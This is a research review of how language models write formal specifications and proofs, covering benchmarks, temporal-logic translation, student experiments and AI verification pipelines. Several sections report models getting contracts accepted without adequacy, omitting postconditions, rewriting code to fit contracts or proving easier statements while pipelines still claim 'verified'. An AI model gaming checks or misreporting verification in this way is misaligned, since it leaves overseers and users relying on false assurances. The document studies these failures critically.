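Misu and colleagues tested the content of each contract by checking it against correct results and altered ones. In the table, "adequate" means that the contract verified, accepted at least three-quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. The first row shows SpecGen, an earlier prompting method, in the configuration whose contracts verified most often. The other rows show OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model.

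| System | SpecGenBench: verified | SpecGenBench: adequate | FormalBench: verified | FormalBench: adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGen | 68% | 44% | 37% | 11% |
| Codex, verifier feedback only | 88% | 60% | 74% | 25% |
| Codex, with feedback on adequacy | 88% | 75% | 69% | 41% |

(Codex worked on a sample of 120 of the 662 FormalBench tasks.)

The newer agent doubled the verification rate on FormalBench, so the older figures are out of date. But only about a third of the verified contracts were adequate, almost the same share as before. The agent had used the verifier's feedback to get contracts accepted. When the researchers also told the agent whether each contract accepted wrong results or rejected right ones, the adequate share of verified contracts rose to 59%. The measure of adequacy is rough, since two human raters agreed with it on 67 of 100 contracts.

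Type checking is an even weaker test. A type checker makes sure that a formula is grammatical and doesn't, for example, add a number to a list. Nair and colleagues gave 350 Lean tasks from VERINA and CLEVER to GPT-5.6 Sol, and with a plain prompt 85% of its specifications passed the type checker. With a different prompt that included worked examples, the model wrote a specification for the area of a triangle. It passed the type checker and correctly required half the base times the height for any non-negative base and height. The CLEVER reference for that task is faulty because it is missing a pair of brackets, but it also passes the type checker.

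Scores for resemblance to a reference are no more reliable. The two triangle specifications scored 0.2 for structural similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only because the software had compared fragments of each. A specification for whole-number square roots scored 0.44, although Lean had accepted a proof that it was equivalent to its reference.

A specification can fail tests without being wrong. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for the VERINA tasks using a plain prompt and three methods from earlier research, and recorded 469 failures and 185 passes. At least 357 of the failures were errors in the testing software, and there was not enough evidence to confirm a mistake in the specification for any of the rest. A specification for removing duplicates from a list scored zero on every test because Lean could not evaluate it automatically, although its meaning appears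 to be right.

A failed proof, like a successful one, is weak evidence of whether a specification captures what was intended. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had models annotate 303 C functions for a verifier that tracks how programs use memory. The preconditions and postconditions kept their intended meaning 92% of the time, but only 31% of the functions verified. Nearly all the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of the tool. Some versions of the task already supplied the contract in formal notation, so the 92% does not measure translation alone.

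### Fifty-nine model specifications and fifty human ones

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, applied the same test to specifications written by people and by models. Researchers with years of theorem-proving experience wrote specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and reviewed each other's work. Six models wrote specifications for the same problems from the English description and a correct Python program.

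Gemini 3 Pro then had to prove in Rocq that each specification accepts every one of hundreds of correct input-output pairs. It also looked for a proof that the specification accepts at least one of ten wrong outputs. Fifty of the human specifications passed both tests, as did model specifications for 59 problems. The researchers conclude that frontier models can produce specifications at a rate approaching that of experts.

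The comparison favours the models because the 59 combines the successes of all six, whereas people had one attempt at each problem. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 46, followed by GPT-5 with 25 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 24.

Neither number is an error rate, because a specification fails the filter if it is wrong or if Gemini can't find one of the proofs. Gemini proved the first test for 124 of the 164 human specifications and all the tests for only 50, which isn't taken as evidence that the other 114 are wrong. Rocq can compute recursive functions directly, and when the researchers rewrote the human specifications without them, Gemini's proofs succeeded far less often. The filter therefore favours specifications that are easy to run.

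People and models mostly succeeded on different problems. Both had a surviving specification for 29 problems, only the models had one for 30, and only the people had one for 21. For the 29 shared problems, Gemini proved nine pairs of specifications equivalent, and Yang and colleagues confirmed three more by reading them. Whether the other 17 pairs are equivalent remains undecided. Whether a person or a model "solved" a problem may have depended largely on the style of the specification.

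Every model specification that passed the correct examples also passed the second test, which used ten wrong outputs, whereas the rejection tests in *Verus-SpecGym* lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 19 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that none failed the second test because there are few ways for a simple program's specification to be too weak. The CLEVER audit found many weak specifications for nearly the same problems, though people had written those. Another possible reason is that the wrong outputs came mostly from small automatic changes to correct programs, which are easier to reject than mistakes a contestant failed to notice.

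The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and they wrote each specification in one attempt without feedback from Rocq. Many didn't compile, including 22% of Gemini's and 33% of GPT-5's. In the CLEVER audit, newer agents that could read the compiler's messages produced specifications judged valid for 87% to 99% of almost the same set of problems. The audit's scoring was far more lenient, but models can clearly do better now than the low scores in this study suggest.

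### English into temporal logic

Contracts for short programs differ considerably from requirements for the robot cell. Andresel and colleagues tested LTL translation with models small enough to run on a company's own computers. Their tool forces the output to be grammatical LTL and gives the model similar worked examples, which helped most with models that had little prior knowledge of LTL. The scores of 50% and 64% on difficult sentences come from a model this small, so they are weak evidence of how the largest models would perform. The 50% score uses the same strict scoring rule as the evaluation of *nl2spec*, an interactive translator.

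*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, ranging from a simple if-then to sentences that need difficult reasoning about time. Each model translated each requirement five times, producing 450 formulas in total. Reviewers recorded why each wrong formula was wrong, looking for patterns such as missing temporal operators, misused operators, mistaken logical assumptions and badly chosen propositions, the basic facts from which a formula is built.

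The Brown University studies gave participants signals such as *red* and *engine*, so they were unlikely to reveal errors in how signals are defined. An engineer starting from a hazard has to decide what *person* means and which sensor detects one. If a language model makes those decisions, the formula can look correct even though its signal represents the wrong thing.

STL formulas also involve physical quantities. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most research on translating English into temporal logic uses true-or-false facts and avoids signals, units and thresholds. For example, if a system records kilopascals and seconds, the requirement "keep the pressure below 2 bar for the first 5 minutes" should become G[0, 300](pressure < 200). A translator that copies the numbers writes G[0, 5](pressure < 2), which sets too strict a pressure limit and applies it for only 5 seconds.

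These results don't show how accurately the best current models translate real safety requirements into LTL or STL. The studies of contracts give some reason to expect models to get the notation right, since LTL has far fewer symbols than Verus or Rocq and a model is less likely to write something that won't parse. They give less reason to expect models to get the meaning right, because a contest problem states all its conditions, while a safety requirement often leaves some unstated.

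### Errors that people make too, and some they don't

Both models and people omit parts of the requirements they translate. Missing conditions were common in CLEVER's human-written references. In *Verus-SpecGym*, models omitted the problem's guarantees about its inputs, and without these a verifier may be unable to prove that a correct program meets its specification. Models also drop temporal operators, as the Brown University students did with G.

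Language models and humans both confuse kinds of numbers. Of 156 specifications by the three best models that Rocq rejected, 45% had type errors, often because the model had treated natural numbers and integers as interchangeable. Rocq won't compile such a formula, so the mistake can't end up in a proof. Several of the human errors in CLEVER were more dangerous because Lean accepted them, such as subtraction that gives zero when the result should be negative.

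GPT-5.3-Codex and the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study also both approved many faulty statements when reviewing them. The two reviewing tasks differed too much to show which reviewer was better.

Copying a fault from the code is a new error in these measurements, but engineers may make it too. Nobody has given them the same task, and people also adjust specifications to fit what they have built. The Rockwell Collins team did so with the flight director switch, but it knowingly added an exception and documented it. A model that writes 70°C because the program contains 70 leaves no such record. The simplest protection is to write the specification before showing the model the code, although Frama-C's results suggest that fewer proofs will then succeed.

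Language models can also return a program with no contract or rewrite the program to fit the contract, two faults that do not appear in the human studies. A verifier does not check for either by default. A person would notice either immediately, and software can catch both by checking that a postcondition exists and that the code is unchanged.

Like the participants in most of the earlier experiments, a model translates a sentence that someone else wrote. If the English is ambiguous, a more capable model can point that out, but it can't determine which meaning the engineer intended.

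## People writing specifications with a language model's help

A person working with a language model can tell it which reading of a sentence is right and notice when a formula leaves something out, but may also accept a faulty formula that looks convincing. Three small experiments compared students' work with and without a model, and their results conflict on whether the model's help improved the work.

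### ChatGPT and the B-method

The B-method describes a system as an "abstract machine" with variables, operations that change them, and invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state. For the robot cell, the variables could record whether somebody is inside and whether the arm is moving, and an invariant could be that the arm never moves while somebody is inside.

Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, tested undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg who had studied the B-method for seven weeks. Six took part in 2023 and ten in 2024. Each had up to two hours to turn an English description of software into a B specification. They could use class notes but not AI. They later did a similar task with ChatGPT available, and two instructors graded the work from both tasks.

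With ChatGPT, the students' average score fell from 78% to 60% in 2023 and from 73% to 71% in 2024. They had particular trouble with invariants, the part most like a safety requirement. Only about a third did well on invariants in either year, even with ChatGPT's help.

The students also reported how much of their confidence in their answers came from ChatGPT. About half said that little of it did. These students tended to write better specifications, and a comparison of the texts confirmed that they had copied less. Distrust may not be the reason their work was better, since students who know the B-method well need less help and can see what is wrong with a bad answer. The researchers had also asked everyone to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as possible while putting correctness first, so weaker students may have kept text they would otherwise have discarded.

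### GPT-4.1 and Dafny

In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that 14 master's students at the University of Porto did much better on Dafny problems when they had help from GPT-4.1. Each student had 30 minutes for a problem about a queue and 30 minutes for one about a search tree. They had GPT-4.1 for only one of the two, and the researchers randomized the order.

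In half of each problem, the student received the contract and had to write only the code to meet it. In the other half, the student received an English description of a method and had to write both the contract and the code.

| Part of the problem | Without help (out of 20) | With help (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for a given contract | 9.90 | 19.52 |
| Write the contract and the code | 8.82 | 15.26 |
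| Both parts | 9.36 | 17.39 |

(The paper says that help added 5.04 points on average, but its own averages differ by 8.03.)

Students gained the most where they had no contract to write. On the part that required one, students with GPT-4.1 scored 2.92 points lower for specification than for code, after the researchers removed one outlier. The specification score also covers annotations that only help with the proof, and the paper gives no matching score for unaided students. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4.1's help improved the combined work, but not how much it improved the contracts.

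Only two students got a fully verified answer from GPT-4.1 on the contract-and-code part without substantial work of their own, compared with seven on the code-only part. One student received a correct answer but didn't recognize it and told the model to revise it. Another, who had written no code without the model's help, scored 19 out of 20 with it but had little confidence in the result.

### A tool with tests for the contract

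The third experiment, also with master's students learning Dafny, tested an editor extension that uses language models to generate missing contracts and proof annotations. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave seven students six short programs each, such as one that finds the smallest item in a list. Four students used the tool on three of the programs and worked manually on the rest, and the other three did the reverse.

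Students succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with the tool and 42.1% without it, and took an average of 6.2 minutes with it and 11.1 without. Each condition had 21 tasks, so 85.7% is 18 successes. No whole number of successes out of 21 gives 42.1%, but 8 out of 19 does, so the researchers may have left out two unaided attempts. If both were failures, including them would lower the unaided rate to 38%.

The code already existed, and each program came with tests that would pass only if the contract was right. Dafny's verifier checks a test using only what the method's contract guarantees and ignores the method's code, so a test can check the contract. In one of the paper's examples, a method should return a position where a value occurs in a list, or −1 if the value is absent. A model wrote a postcondition that also allowed results below −1. The code satisfied it, but the tests failed because the contract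 guaranteed too little.

Such tests don't catch everything. For the same method, a model wrote a postcondition requiring the *first* position where the value occurs. This was too strong, because the English description allows any position. But the code happens to return the first position, so it satisfied the contract and the ordinary tests passed. The researchers exposed the error with a test that should fail. For the list 3, 2, 1, 3, the verifier should not be able to prove from the contract that a search for 3 returns the first item. When Faria and colleagues ran models without human help on 110 programs, four specifications needed extra tests of this kind.

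### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time allowed | Score without help | Score with help | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-method, 2023 (6 students) | 2 hours | 78% | 60% | ChatGPT, free version GPT-3.5 |
| B-method, 2024 (10 students) | 2 hours | 73% | 71% | ChatGPT, free version GPT-4 |
| Dafny, code and contracts (14 students) | 30 minutes per problem | 47% | 87% | GPT-4.1 |
| Dafny, contracts for existing code (7 students) | 15 minutes per task | 42% of tasks | 86% of tasks | Not named |

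Better models probably explain part of the difference, since the results improve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Newer models have overtaken all three. The extension in the last experiment could call models from four companies, and the paper doesn't report which ones the students used. The paper's separate tests without people used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are also out of date. The Luxembourg finding is therefore weak evidence about how ChatGPT would affect the same students' work now.

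The time allowed may matter as much. The Luxembourg students had two hours and did fairly well unaided, so ChatGPT had less room to help. The Dafny students had 30 minutes or less and often failed unaided, and a model that writes quickly would raise their scores even if they could have written equally good contracts in an afternoon. The last experiment allowed up to 15 minutes for each of six tasks but limited the whole session to an hour. Safety engineers usually have longer to work on a requirement, so they may gain less from a model.

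The tasks also differed in how students could notice mistakes. All students had software that reported errors in the formal notation, and many pasted those reports into the chat. Only the students with the editor extension also had tests that could show that a contract was wrong even when it was grammatical and provable. An engineer would have to write such tests first.

The order of the tasks could have biased the Luxembourg result in either direction. Everyone worked unaided first, so practice should have raised the second score. But the first task counted for 30% of the course mark, and students received no incentive to take part in the study, so they may have tried less hard with ChatGPT. No comparison group did both tasks unaided. The Dafny experiments avoided most of this problem by varying which task participants did with help.

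All the groups were small. Among six students, one or two poor answers could account for much of the 18-point drop in 2023, and a two-point change among ten students is consistent with either moderate benefit or moderate harm. The Dafny gains are probably too large to be due to chance, at least for the 14 students, 13 of whom did better with help.

Only the Luxembourg experiment directly measured how well people turned English into a specification, without mixing in code or starting from a finished program. It also used the oldest language models.

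### Correcting a formula phrase by phrase

The students in these experiments mostly used a general chat window or a button. Other researchers have designed the conversation so that a person can find and correct a misreading. An early example is *nl2spec*, which Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built for LTL. It shows which phrase of the English became which part of the formula, so the user can correct that part instead of rewriting the whole formula.

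For example, the tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both to be true always. For the robot cell, that would mean somebody is always inside. The list of parts showed how the tool had translated "b holds as well", and once the user changed that part to "→ b", the model produced the correct formula, G(a → b). The tool also runs the translation several times, shows how often the results agree, and lists the alternatives in a menu.

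To test it, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a model to find hard, each with the formula they meant. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 correctly at the first attempt and 31 (86%) after up to three rounds of corrections per sentence. The researchers appear to have made the corrections themselves, already knowing the right formula. The result therefore shows that correcting the parts can lead the model to the right formula, but it doesn't show that a user would know which part to correct. Both figures are now of historical interest because the models are so old.

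Whether a formula counted as right also depended on what one person had in mind. One expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where ∨ means "or". This formula requires b to hold in the same step as a or one step later. The tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b to hold exactly two steps later. Many readers would instead expect the sentence to mean that b holds in both of the next two steps. If a is an alarm and b is a closed valve, the expert's formula lets the valve open again after one step.

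Another of the paper's examples did not need a human decision. Cosler and colleagues present "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as ambiguous because it can be bracketed in two ways, but the two readings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are logically equivalent. Both mean a W b. A tool that first checked the readings for equivalence would not have had to ask the user to choose between them.

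The main limitation for a domain expert is that the parts are still written in logic, so someone who confuses U with W could approve a wrong part. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* therefore has models add a short explanation that links each phrase to its part of the formula. It also briefly discusses software that draws the formula as a timeline.

### Answering questions before there is a formula

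A model can also generate questions about unclear wording before it writes any logic. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to detect missing information, such as a deadline of "soon", and another to detect ambiguous sentences. GPT-4o then wrote the questions. Ten graduate students and researchers, each with at least three years' experience of STL, answered them. The sentences they clarified came from existing datasets, not from their own requirements.

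The formulas matched the reference 67% of the time on one dataset and 71% on the other, about 14 points more on each than with the best earlier method, which asked no questions. When five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, handled the whole conversation themselves, asking questions raised their scores by 4 to 6 points on one dataset and lowered them by 1 to 3 points on the other. The paper nevertheless concludes that interactive methods do better. Newer models have since replaced all five models.

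Clear answers don't guarantee a correct formula, as the paper's own worked example shows. The requirement is that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The tool asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user says that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The tool then produces:

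F[10, 150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30](x₂ < 0.5)

This formula does not reflect the second answer. G is outside the F, so its 30 seconds start at the beginning of the trace instead of when x₁ crosses the threshold. Suppose x₁ is a reactor's temperature and x₂ its heater power. If the reactor overheats after 100 seconds, the formula limits the heater's power only during the first 30 seconds and allows full power afterwards. G[10, 150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0, 30](x₂ < 0.5)) would at least start the 30 seconds at the right moment, though it restarts them for as long as x₁ stays high. The tool also turned a decrease *of* 0.5 into a value *below* 0.5. An engineer who had just answered two sensible questions could easily assume that the formula reflected the answers.

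The loss of information between the answer and the formula may be a general problem. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked up to three or up to ten questions about each of 189 programming tasks before a model wrote a Lean specification. Another copy of Sonnet played the developer and could see the correct specification, so its answers were probably better informed than most people's would be. Even so, the share of correct specifications after the questions fell by as much as 4.2 percentage points or rose by as much as 6.3, depending on which model wrote the Lean.

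GPT-5.6 had the best result, rising from 59.3% without questions to 65.6% with three questions allowed. It got 24 tasks right that it had previously failed, but failed 12 that it had previously got right. The new failures were mostly in postconditions. None of the changes was statistically significant, although GPT-5.6's came close. A few of the gains may not be corrections, because the scoring software couldn't evaluate some of the specifications that failed without questions. Allaham and colleagues didn't test human users.

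Questions can also help the person notice what they have left unsaid. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering to produce a Python program with ChatGPT-4o. A third started from a short task description. Another third first filled in a simple English template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest filled in a longer template that also covered invariants, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and behaviours the system must not exhibit.

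The simple template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, and the longer one reduced them by 47.2%. People who used the longer template wrote better programs and judged them more cautiously, while those without it overestimated how many tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points. The headings closely match the categories of hidden test, so they may have pointed people towards what the researchers planned to check. The participants didn't write formal logic, but safety requirements consist largely of invariants and forbidden behaviours, and an engineer could fill in such a template before formalizing them.

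### Accepting or rejecting examples

A person who can't read a formula can still say whether a particular behaviour should be allowed. A tool can therefore generate several candidate formulas and show the person a behaviour that some of them allow and others forbid. Suppose a model generates two formulas for the robot cell, one with U and one with W. The tool shows the engineer a trace in which a person enters, the arm stops, and nobody ever presses reset. If the engineer accepts this trace, the tool discards the formula with U, which forbids it.

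Prasad, Austen and colleagues built their tool, *pick*, on this principle. It works with LTL, access-control rules and regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. They found that people did significantly better by judging examples than by choosing among candidate expressions. In their LTL test, participants had essentially no knowledge of the logic and only classified traces. The tool asks few questions because its designers expect people to tire and make more mistakes as the number grows.

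If the user's answers rule out every candidate, the tool can report that none fits. It gives no such warning when all the candidates share a mistake. For example, if every formula for the robot cell lets the arm restart when somebody presses reset with a person still inside, the tool does not need to show the user that event to choose between the formulas.

The bias towards approval seen in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments could also leave reviewers with specifications that are too weak. When one candidate formula allows everything that another allows and more, any example that separates them is one that only the weaker formula allows, so approving the example eliminates the stronger formula.

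The best evidence from working programmers concerns code rather than logic. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, which shows the user a test for which candidate programs give different results. If the task is to "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might reject a test whose expected result contains duplicates, and TiCoder then discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 people, whom Lahiri describes as professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort. They only had to judge a single input and output. A trace of a safety system can involve many signals over a long period, which makes this judgment harder.

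Two newer methods for writing formal specifications have so far been tested with simulated users. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) finds a case on which two candidate formulas differ, such as inserting an empty value into a collection, and asks which outcome the programmer intended. In its experiments, a program that knew the correct formula gave the answers. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) learns an LTLf formula from traces that a teacher labels and from answers to questions in English. It found the right formula for every problem in its test set with few questions, but it assumes a limit on the formula's size. Tests with people and with wrong labels remain future work. Results from a simulated user that never misjudges a trace are an upper limit on how well such a method could work for an engineer.

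### Who has used these tools

None of these studies tested practising safety engineers or asked people to formalize requirements for a system they were responsible for. The participants closest to working engineers were the developers in the TiCoder study, who judged ordinary code. The people with the most training in logic were the researchers and graduate students who answered ClarifySTL's questions.

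In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students, all trained in the C specification language ACSL, rated specifications on a five-point scale. They rated those from the SpecSyn tool about as highly as the reference specifications. A high rating shows only that a specification seemed clear and accurate to its readers, and people often approve faulty specifications.

A safety engineer could answer some questions better than any of these participants, such as how long a heater must stay off or whether an operator can press reset from inside the cell. No experiment has yet measured this advantage, but it would be greatest in tools with questions about physical behaviour and smallest in tools that require the user to correct a subformula.

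## What "verified" covers when AI writes the specification

TiCoder and *pick* depend on a person to reject a wrong reading. Some newer pipelines take a request in English and have AI write the specification, the code and the proof, with nobody reviewing the steps in between. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes much of the current interest in verification to AI coding, which leaves engineers with programs they don't fully understand. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes an invalid proof, because the proof checker will reject it.

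That is a good argument about proofs. It doesn't extend to specifications, because no checker can compare a specification with what somebody wanted.

### From a request to a "verified" program

Suppose an engineer asks such a pipeline for insulin pump software and writes, "The pump must never deliver more than 10 units in any hour." The requirement can get lost at any of five stages:

1. An agent divides the program into parts, perhaps one that calculates each dose and one that records past doses. The hourly limit involves both, so it may not appear in the specification of either.
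2. Another agent specifies each part. For the dose calculator it writes "dose ≤ 10", which limits a single dose but not the hourly total.
3. Another agent writes the code. A program that gives 10 units every ten minutes, or 60 an hour, satisfies the specification.
4. Another agent revises the code until the verifier accepts it. If the code's contract never refers to the specification, the verifier doesn't compare the two.
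5. A tool translates the code into another language and connects it to the pump. If the calculator counts in tenths of a unit and the pump in whole units, the patient gets ten times the intended dose. The proof doesn't cover the conversion.

The pipeline can still report that the program is verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three of them: the verifier accepted the program, the proof refers to the specification, and the specification captures the requirement.

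### Proofs without a postcondition

To show how much these can differ, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In this pipeline, a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a tool converts it to Python. Vempaty's team used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for every problem in three benchmarks of short coding tasks.

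| Benchmark | Programs accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition names part of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

(For LiveCodeBench, the paper's table gives 10.6% in the middle column because it leaves out 26 programs that later failed to compile or run.)

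On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked that they were well formed and would finish running, but it had no specification of the correct output to check them against.

The prompt is a likely reason for the gap. Vempaty and colleagues copied it word for word from the original paper. Its worked example is a method without a postcondition, followed by a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model produced programs with the same structure. Vempaty and colleagues therefore direct their criticism at the practice of reporting only an acceptance rate, not at the pipeline itself. They didn't try a prompt that included a postcondition, so they can't say how much of the gap the prompt caused.

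The 1.9% is also easy to misread, because the test behind it checks only whether the postcondition contains a name from the specification, not what the postcondition means. For a program that doubles a number, the test would reject "result = 2 × x" because the formula names nothing from a separate specification, yet it would accept a named condition defined as "true", which every result satisfies. The 94.7% is more useful because a missing postcondition is always inadequate.

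Of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted on HumanEval, 1,519 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Only 1,270 programs passed a stricter set of tests, including any that Dafny had not accepted. At least 355 of the accepted programs, or 22%, therefore gave a wrong answer or failed in some other way.

Programs with a postcondition passed the ordinary tests 80% of the time, compared with 94% for programs without one. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that writing specifications harms code, and Vempaty and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion.

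### When the proof does refer to the specification

Vempaty and colleagues found the problem in their own pipeline, VCG, which assigns planning, specification, coding and proof to separate agents. In an audit before VCG's release, about 27% of the parts that Dafny had accepted failed the naming test, though the researchers caution that this estimate needs checking against the original records. They then made the test compulsory, and all 18,008 verified parts in their experiments passed it.

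A proof can refer to a specification that is far too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification's condition, *MaxCorrect*, only requires the result to be at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 passes both the verifier and the naming test.

To see how often verified programs were wrong, the researchers took programs in which every part had a proof and ran them on tests the agents had not seen. On a Rust version of MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%). On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a set of contest problems, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

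A faulty specification is only one possible cause of these failures. The translation from Dafny to Rust could have introduced a fault, parts that were each correct could have failed when combined, or the test itself could have been wrong. Vempaty and colleagues didn't determine how many failures had each cause, so 11.48% and 14.82% are not error rates for specifications.

These figures could also be too low as a measure of bad specifications, because the hidden tests run the program. If the model writes a weak specification and a correct program, the tests pass. Another result in the paper suggests that this happened often:

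| VeriContest programs | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 6,870 |
| Every part verified | 1,545 |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 1,316 |
| Also passed separate checks of the specification | 535 |

The specification checks tested whether the precondition was equivalent to the benchmark's own and whether the postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 41% of the programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests also passed these checks. Some good specifications may have failed because the software couldn't evaluate them, as happened to Nair and colleagues. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of relying on AI-written specifications after the code changes.

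These were small, self-contained exercises, and no person reviewed the specifications. An engineer who read "dose ≤ 10" might well notice that "per hour" was missing. All the programs came from one model, which Anthropic has since replaced, and newer models may write better specifications.

### One property for 123 libraries

A team can avoid much of this translation by proving the same general property for many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the start-up Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

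The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source software. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property Claude proved was that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects to hold whenever the program reaches it. Rocq checked the proofs, which cover 239 places where fuzz tests call the libraries' code.

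People had therefore supplied most of the specification before Claude began. Anthropic and Theorem stated the general property, and the existing fuzz tests specified the functions to call and the assertions that had to hold. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the conversion of fuzz tests into formal specifications as automatic. Nobody had to translate each library's documentation into logic, because "does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for a file compressor.

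An error in the general property would affect every proof, as with a specification pattern, but people can examine the property once and very carefully. They also have good evidence that the property isn't vacuously true of every program. OpenNET reports that Claude's attempts at the proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

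The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux behaves as the researchers' model of it does.
- The processor uses the RISC-V instruction set and works correctly.

The last of these assumptions limits the proofs to a kind of processor that most computers don't use. A compiler produces different machine code for each kind of processor, so a proof about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't automatically apply to the version on a laptop. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Leip's team has produced an end-to-end proof for an x86 program running on Linux, so this assumption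 may soon matter less.

Testing of a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, found a bug outside the code that the proofs covered. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proofs covered the zlib program but assumed that the runtime was correct. A passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) adds that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program itself.

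### What a program must do besides not crash

An insulin pump can satisfy the no-crash property while delivering 60 units in an hour, or while never delivering any insulin. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Before anyone can prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone has to state those rules, which again requires translating requirements accurately into a formal specification.

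Assertions narrow the gap a little. If the pump's programmers had written an assertion that the hourly total is at most 10, a no-crash proof would cover the limit, because a failed assertion counts as a crash. But the proof still wouldn't cover a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

The same project included proofs of more specific behaviour. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. To check this against real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This is a strong check on a specification, but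 it needs an existing system that already behaves correctly, which an engineer designing a new pump doesn't have.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) verified the code of the encrypted messaging service Signal, as compiled for AArch64, an instruction set common in phones. They had to state many application-specific requirements. One was forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Another was post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft.

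An AI agent wrote these specifications in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specification, which prevents an agent from proving an easier statement instead. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

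This project comes closer than the library proofs to a safety engineer's task, because its specifications describe what a particular product must achieve. It also had an advantage that many safety projects lack, because cryptographers have spent decades defining and debating properties such as forward secrecy. No comparable literature defines how a new robot cell should behave when somebody presses reset from inside it.

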